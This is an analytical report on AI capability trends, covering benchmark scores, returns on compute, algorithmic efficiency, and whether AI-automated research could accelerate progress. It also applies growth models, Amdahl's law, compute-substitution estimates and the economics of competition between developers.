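| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer through its screen) | 65.7% | 72.6% |

Astra's gain in computer use was smaller than its gains on three of the four coding tests. On the fourth, it scored lower than its predecessor. A percentage point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another, so these results alone can't show that coding is improving faster than computer use. Speed improved more than the OSWorld score did. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

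Much professional work can't be checked automatically, so Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and had the results marked by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard, with an average of 65% for the best two, Fable 5.1 and Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a repeat of the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none met the standard, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

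This is a small test by one employer, and a model that meets 65% of the marking criteria has done a lot of useful work. But the model that solved nearly every Tier 4 problem in FrontierMath could not produce a graphic or an article that Epoch would accept from its staff. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reaches a similar judgement, based on trials of Fable 5.2 on games, business plans and other projects. It describes the model as almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

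Some gains also appear outside the usual training subjects. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the model also improved on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, at 53.9%. OpenAI claims large gains in professional work for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, including a pass rate on legal assignments more than twice that of Fable 5.2 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Progress in these subjects is therefore fast too, but few of them have long records of results to compare with those for code and mathematics, and many of the results come from the developers themselves.

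### How many points go with a tenfold rise in compute?

A rough return on computing power comes from dividing the yearly rise in the ECI by the yearly growth in compute, measured in factors of ten. Let $g$ be the rise in points, $k$ the yearly growth in physical compute and $e$ the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute is needed to reach the same capability because methods have improved. Then:

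$$\text{points per tenfold rise} = \frac{g}{\log_{10}(k \times e)}$$

Suppose training compute for leading models grows fivefold a year and the ECI rises by 15 points a year. Since $\log_{10} 5 \approx 0.70$, a tenfold increase in compute goes with a rise of about $15 / 0.70 \approx 21$ points. If compute grew only fourfold a year, the figure would be about 25 points.

Better methods also account for some of the improvement. If efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain) grows fifteenfold a year, and a tenfold increase in it is associated with about 13 points. This result depends strongly on the efficiency estimate.

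| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | ECI points per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 21 |
| 3 times | 15 times | 13 |
| 10 times | 50 times | 9 |
| 60 times | 300 times | 6 |

The same calculation can be done for time horizons, which grew about 6.3-fold a year between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A tenfold rise in physical compute went with a horizon about 14 times as long. For a tenfold rise in effective compute, which here includes a threefold efficiency gain, the horizon was about five times as long.

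These accounting figures would be the same even if compute had contributed almost nothing and another factor had driven progress. Over the same years, companies also bought more training tasks, employed more research staff and received more customer feedback. Spreading the points over effective compute doesn't solve this problem, because researchers estimate efficiency from how much less compute a later model needed to match an earlier one. That method counts any improvement that physical compute doesn't explain as efficiency, including the effect of better data or of training on tasks that resemble the benchmark.

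Comparing companies at about the same date helps, because they can all use published methods. By the estimates in Voronoi's chart, Anthropic's research compute cost about 23 times as much as Z.ai's and 29 times as much as MiniMax's. Its best model in the ECI table scored about 10 points more than Z.ai's and 15 more than MiniMax's. That is roughly 8 and 10 points for each tenfold difference in spending, less than the 13 points in the calculation over time. One explanation is that the two Chinese companies saved money by learning from the leaders. Another is that efficiency improves faster than threefold a year, since the calculation over time would give 9 points if the gain were tenfold. Two comparisons are too few to rule out either explanation, and the spending figures do not exactly match the models' training periods.

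GPT-5 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5, though its final training run was probably smaller. The calculation therefore describes an industry over several years and is a poor way to predict what one training run will achieve.

### Why efficiency estimates disagree

The usual estimate of a threefold yearly gain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, and the interval corresponds to gains of about 1.8 to 5.3 times.

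In December 2025, Ho and a partly different group of colleagues returned to the question in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI. The method puts many models on one scale, so they could compare how much training compute equally capable models had used. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. In a summary, Epoch AI calls the work "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together".

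That same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, suggested a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. His figure estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier, because a developer that follows can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, which the stronger model's developer could not do. The 60× figure is therefore not an estimate of how much more a leading developer gets from the same budget each year, and using it in the returns calculation probably understates compute's contribution.

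How much a new method improves efficiency also depends on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations of the past decade one at a time in small models. Earlier work had implied a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but these experiments could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older networks that transformers replaced. The advantage of transformers grew with the amount of compute. Such an improvement helps little without a large compute budget, so part of what looks like progress in methods also depends on spending.

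### Cheaper results and an expensive frontier

Customers see progress partly as lower prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, November 2025) compared the cost of running models on benchmarks and found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen five- to tenfold a year. Some of that came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which anyone can host, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. They estimated that better methods cut prices about threefold a year, close to the older estimate for training. Epoch has since found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

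The best results can stay expensive or become more so, because developers get them partly by using larger models and letting them reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from more costly models. OpenAI's November releases show how much a small gain in performance can cost. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost per task.

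Hardware also helps in ways that total computing power doesn't measure. How quickly an AI model can answer a customer depends on how fast chips read from memory and exchange data, as well as on how fast they calculate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So even if spending on chips had produced no better models, it would have allowed considerably more use of the existing ones.

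As prices fall, customers get last year's best performance for a fraction of its earlier price, a benefit that the ECI frontier does not measure. But developers can charge a high price for a new capability for only a short time, so much of the value of their research spending goes to customers, which reduces the developers' return on investment.

### Does reasoning training explain the faster progress?

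According to Epoch AI, progress on the ECI sped up in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, such as o1, and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully on four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. On the first three measures, a single straight line predicted worse than two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started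 higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data are consistent with a sudden break but don't prove there was one.

Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. Its tasks involve writing code, so the faster progress did not extend to all programming. A model gets only five attempts to submit a working program and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not emphasised in RL. This supports the idea that training on particular kinds of task drove the faster gains elsewhere. However, WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

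Pairs of closely related models give more direct evidence. The table uses Epoch's ECI scores for models with and without extended reasoning.

| Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1, 142.7 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025), 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025), 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024), 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.2 | 1.0 |

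DeepSeek's pair of models is the most informative because the company has described how it made both. R1 gained nearly half a year of progress at the recent pace, using RL compute that outside estimates put at no more than about a fifth of the pretraining compute. However, the gains vary widely, and part of each comes from letting the model write more before it answers.

Reasoning training still can't explain the whole speed-up, because models without it also began improving faster. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose another 10 points by the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a pace of about 11 points a year. Epoch's average of 6 points a year for these models covers both periods. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so the gain in the first period may have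 been larger than 1.4 points. Some of the later models may also have learned from RL or from reasoning models' answers, even though Epoch doesn't class them as reasoning models. But larger training runs and better data probably contributed too, which would fit a speed-up dated to five months before o1.

The choice of benchmarks could exaggerate the 2024 acceleration. People design new tests around what current models can nearly do, and *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, uses the acceleration as an example of why this matters. It compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. If the tests added to the index after 2024 favoured the skills that developers were training hardest, the line would steepen even if broader ability were improving no faster than before. Epoch warns that the three measures that sped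 up are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

A further acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including scores for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their finding that progress on Anthropic's capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause this. If compute grew at its earlier rate, each tenfold increase in compute came with almost twice as many index points as before.

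Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that the index covers easily checked tasks, so it may overstate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The evidence for a broader change depends on data about unreleased models, and no other developer has given outsiders comparable data.

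## What happens if the models speed up AI research?

The largest return developers hope for from coding and mathematics models is help with building the next generation of models. AI research automation, the use of AI models to develop better ones, would produce more progress per dollar of research spending. If it worked well enough, progress could speed up even in a year when spending didn't rise, and past returns on spending would be a poor guide to later ones.

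Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic had not reached that point and didn't think it was inevitable, but believed it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. According to thezvi, "closing the loop" is the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Companies use a prospectus to warn investors about whatever might hurt the business, so the claim is better evidence of what Anthropic is attempting than of whether it will succeed.

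In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. It also claims to have built an "automated research intern" that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Google uses AI to varying degrees in almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas. Several of that paper's authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and most of the others are academics or policy researchers.

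### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Anthropic divides model development into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers choose experiments and interpret the results. AI speeds up some of this work much more than the rest.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The 50 days of coding shrink to 5, but the other 50 days remain. The project now takes 55 days, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would still take 50 days. When AI makes a share $q$ of the work $s$ times faster, the overall speed-up is:

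$$\frac{1}{(1-q) + q/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows what it implies for larger shares.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | That work becomes 10 times faster | That work becomes 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 |

A developer whose AI helps with half the work gains little from making that half even faster and much more from having the AI help with other tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both kinds of improvement in a growth model, where better technology lets each unit of computing power do more research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

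Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Employees also produce far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they choose different work when AI makes coding easier. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The formula leaves out what Anthropic gained from these fixes, though the gain was probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's normal work, because Anthropic had not previously thought the fixes worth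 a person's time.

How much AI speeds up research overall depends on how much of the research is work that it speeds up. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take an improvement roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, disputes that estimate. Redwood guesses that making the staff's work about five times as fast would be enough to double the pace, and thinks a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project would put the figure at about eight.

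Under Amdahl's law, a small disagreement about how much research time people's work takes up can produce such different answers. If doubling the pace requires a 40-fold speed-up of people's work, that work makes up about 51% of research time. If a fivefold speed-up is enough, it makes up about 63%. Neither side used this formula, but it suggests that settling the question requires measuring quite precisely where research time goes.

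### What developers measure inside their own companies

Anthropic's best-known measure is the share of merged code (code accepted into its main codebase) that Claude writes. This share passed 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has very little value.

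Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than the fourfold figure from the staff poll, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It also cites METR's work on programmers who overestimated how much AI helped them.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0, for work without AI, to AL5, for work AI does with no person involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

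Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls these figures the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and the pace of research could rise by much less. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and nothing else had changed, the work overall would have been only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also speeds up tasks that people lead, or lower, because people still have to supervise the tasks Claude leads. The ratings are also uncertain. Anthropic bases them on Slack messages and other work records and, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI judge AI's work.

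Tests of particular research skills show large gains on tasks with a clear score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

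In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic tested how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The starting gap was the difference between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and the score was the share of that gap the researchers closed. Two people closed about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, with about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

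A model's judgement about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The first result shows newer models are improving, but the second is a reason to doubt that their judgement matches the researchers' overall.

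As the models improve, developers' own tests, like outside benchmarks, stop distinguishing between them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. By then, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. Anthropic had also surveyed its staff, and METR expected the company to correct its report because one respondent had never directly answered a key question about the model's abilities.

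OpenAI's figures show a similar contrast between heavy use and uncertain results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That is evidence that OpenAI's researchers find the models useful, but it doesn't measure research output. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

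An independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), found the same division between execution and judgement. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete every technical step of a study without producing research that specialists accept.

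METR found that Anthropic's internal capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. This is more direct evidence because it concerns the pace of progress itself, but it doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI's help with research. Better training data or a new method that people discovered could have had the same effect.

Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if Claude never develops good judgement. Breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people spend most of their time choosing directions while Claude does the rest, each person can direct much more work. This is plausible as long as good directions remain plentiful, but if easy improvements run out, the extra work will bring diminishing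 gains.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Economists have a standard growth model for research in which new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. Let $A$ be the quality of a developer's software, meaning how much it can achieve with a given amount of computing power, and let $E$ be research effort. Software then improves at the rate:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

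The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) shows how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) shows how quickly ideas become harder to find. When it is above zero, the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as the software gets better. Their ratio is the returns parameter:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

With an $r$ of 1.5, each doubling of research effort eventually leads to one and a half doublings of software quality. As long as people do the research, the developer must keep adding staff to keep progress steady.

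Full automation changes this because better software increases the research effort. If a developer doubles the efficiency of its software, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so $E$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda - \beta}$. If $r$ is above 1, the growth rate rises, because the added researchers more than make up for the harder problems. If $r$ is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if $r$ is below 1, it falls toward zero even though AI does all the research.

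The table shows how long each doubling of software quality would take, starting from 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for the current pace. The row for 0.8 assumes $\lambda$ is 1.

| Returns parameter $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 5.4 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The last row uses the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of $r$ for three fields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if $r$ stayed at this average and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

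The estimates are too uncertain to show that this would happen. Their 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress fades. Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort by counting people who had published papers, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields and work that companies keep secret. Computing power also grew quickly over the period they studied. If some of the progress came from that growth, the returns to research effort alone would be lower. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise $r$.

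The average estimate also has a $\lambda$ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1. With $\lambda$ at 1 and the same $r$ of 1.39, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. The time changes even though $r$ doesn't because the ratio of the two exponents determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down, and how quickly that happens depends on the difference between them.

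Developers are less limited by the number of AI researchers they could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of human work. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level models would need no more computing power than today's, and running that many would leave OpenAI with no capacity to serve customers. Even a tenth of the low estimate of 2 million would be far more than the thousands of researchers that leading developers employ.

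### Can more researchers replace more chips?

Those 20 million AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments. If an idea is worthless until it has been tested on a large model, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power.

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, written $\sigma$ (sigma), which measures how readily a company replaces one with the other when their relative prices change. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing power. If it is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. The table uses Whitfill and Wu's formula to show how much total research effort would rise if AI multiplied the labour while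 computing power stayed fixed, assuming that the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 35 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as the example of the 100-day project, which never becomes more than twice as fast. At any elasticity below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Software improvement could then keep accelerating only if each advance made the next one so much easier that a fixed human staff would already have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible.

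The elasticity estimate uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of 2.58 implies that limited computing power would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

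Whitfill and Wu then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, instead of measuring raw computing power. Those models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power got cheaper. This change alone lowered the estimate to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

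The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Better software wouldn't remove the problem, because it reduces the compute needed for training and experiments by the same proportion, and a developer would use the compute saved to train a larger model.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute that year, which suggests a very different ratio. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if the number of experiments companies ran per training run changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

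The RL experiments by Khatri and colleagues support both views. The first half of a long run predicted the second, so careful researchers can save computing power. But small runs sometimes favoured the wrong recipe, so developers probably can't avoid large experiments altogether. AI researchers might get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, but nobody has measured how much. Developers could find out by giving some teams more AI labour and others more computing power, then comparing their progress.

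Training time can also limit progress. A leading model can take three months or more to train, and adding researchers doesn't shorten a run that has already begun. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model with further RL, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement this can bring.

### Is AI's help already large enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's models help enough for progress to speed up by itself, before full automation. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it means that capabilities improve ever faster without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model it happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

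$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first, which corresponds to the returns parameter $r$, is the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the yearly growth of research effort. The second, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the proportional rise in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the ECI. The third, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is the number of ECI points gained from each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency.

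The estimate assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so a 1% increase in research effort raises efficiency by 1%. It also assumes that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 ECI points, which means a 1% gain adds about 0.065 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least another 1%, so each full point must increase it by at least about 15%.

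For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model was released in February 2025, it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now multiplies their output by four, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point brought an average gain of about 9%, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration. The true gain in research effort was probably smaller, because the fourfold estimate is probably too high and covers only people's work.

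But the average may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Neither group has measurements that would show how close those systems are.

The threshold itself also moves with the assumptions.

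| Assumption | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% |
| Efficiency improves tenfold a year | 7% |
| Efficiency improves tenfold a year, and each tenfold rise adds 9 ECI points | 12% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% |

The tenfold figure is a recent Epoch AI estimate that covers every stage of development, whereas the threefold estimate covers only pretraining. Changing this figure alone would lower the threshold below the 9% that Anthropic's survey implies. But if efficiency has grown faster than people thought, each tenfold rise must have added fewer ECI points, and correcting for this puts the threshold back above 9%. The last row accounts for OpenAI's 100-fold increase in internal coding use. If developers now put much more effort into research and efficiency still improves only threefold, the return on that effort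 is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

Spending figures could help to settle this. A company that manages its research budget well will spend more on the inputs that contribute more, so the share it spends on running AI researchers is a rough guide to their contribution. Using older studies, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. At the 30% estimate, a developer would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold, and at the 15% estimate even the entire budget would barely be enough. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share at any developer. It can't be worked out from Anthropic's accounts either, because they don't separate the cost of running AI researchers from the cost of training runs, experiments and office work.

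### Faster research in some subjects only

A self-sustaining acceleration could be limited to tasks that a computer can check, such as making training code run faster, and much of programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that are useful in the wider economy. Narrow abilities could improve faster and faster while a model's writing, management or laboratory work improved at the old pace.

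Such a spurt could also end quickly. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already uses half of their capacity, even perfect code would run only twice as fast. When training depends on two processes and AI improves only one, the other soon limits further gains. AI researchers might also discover methods that, like the transformer, work best at large scale, and a developer couldn't fully use them until it bought more chips.

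Better models also bring in revenue, which speeds up further progress by paying for more computing power and data. This doesn't require AI to do any research, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is self-evidently already happening at AI companies. It is slower than progress through software improvements, because a developer can use those almost immediately but often waits more than a year for new computing power.

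## Does competition make progress faster?

AI developers compete for the same customers, chips and researchers, and each sets its budget partly by watching the others. Rivalry can speed up research by giving each company more reason to spend and by putting several teams on the same problem. It can also waste money, because rivals keep their results secret and repeat each other's experiments, and it can push down prices, which leaves less to spend on research. Economists have studied this balance since the 1960s, but their models differ on how much each company will spend and what happens to those that fall behind.

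### Why a rival can raise the incentive to invest

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a company with no rivals has less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Suppose a secure monopolist earns $3 billion a year from its current model and would earn $5 billion from a better one. The better model is worth only $2 billion a year to the monopolist, because it replaces profits the company already has. It is worth the full $5 billion to a newcomer, which has no existing profits to replace. But if the monopolist fears it will lose its existing $3 billion when the newcomer builds the better model first, it has as much reason to invest as the newcomer.

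Arrow was writing about inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product that competes with the old one. In its model, a monopolist has more reason to innovate than a company with one rival, provided the new product is better than the old one. A company that owns both products can keep the old one's price high, while a rival would cut that price to keep its customers. AI developers face rivals of this kind, since several companies sell the performance of slightly older models at a small fraction of the price of the best ones.

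### Four developers and one discovery

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled research as a race in which the first company to make a discovery takes the whole prize. Money buys each company a yearly rate of discovery, $h$. The chance of success in the next month is always the same, however long the company has already been trying. When companies work independently their rates add up, and the average wait for the first discovery is:

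$$T = \frac{1}{h(x_1) + h(x_2) + \dots + h(x_n)}$$

As an invented example, suppose a developer that spends $x$ billion dollars a year has a rate of $h(x) = 0.2\sqrt{x}$, so four times the money only doubles the rate. The last column is the yearly spending multiplied by the average wait.

| Developers | Combined yearly rate | Average wait | Average total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at $4 billion a year | 0.4 | 2.5 years | $10 billion |
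| One, at $16 billion | 0.8 | 1.25 years | $20 billion |
| Four independent ones, at $4 billion each | 1.6 | 0.63 years | $10 billion |
| Four that duplicate each other, at $4 billion each | 0.4 | 2.5 years | $40 billion |

The four independent developers need half as long as a single developer with the same $16 billion. This assumes that returns diminish inside each company, perhaps because its researchers share the same habits and managers. If returns instead diminish across the whole field because good ideas are scarce, the wait is 1.25 years whether or not the money is split. Splitting it could even delay the discovery if the decisive experiment costs more than any of the four can afford. That is a real possibility in AI, where the benefits of some methods appear only in very large models.

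Real rivals repeat some of each other's work. If half of each developer's work repeats what the others do, the combined rate is 1.0 and the wait is one year. The four are then still faster than the single $16 billion developer, and they lose that advantage only when more than two thirds of their work is the same.

Loury's model also predicts how much each company would choose to spend. A company spends less when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to win, but the first discovery still comes sooner. If the four developers in the example each cut their budgets to $2 billion, the average wait would be about 0.88 years, far shorter than if a single developer spent $4 billion. Each company still spends more than would be best for society, because it ignores the losses its own success causes its rivals.

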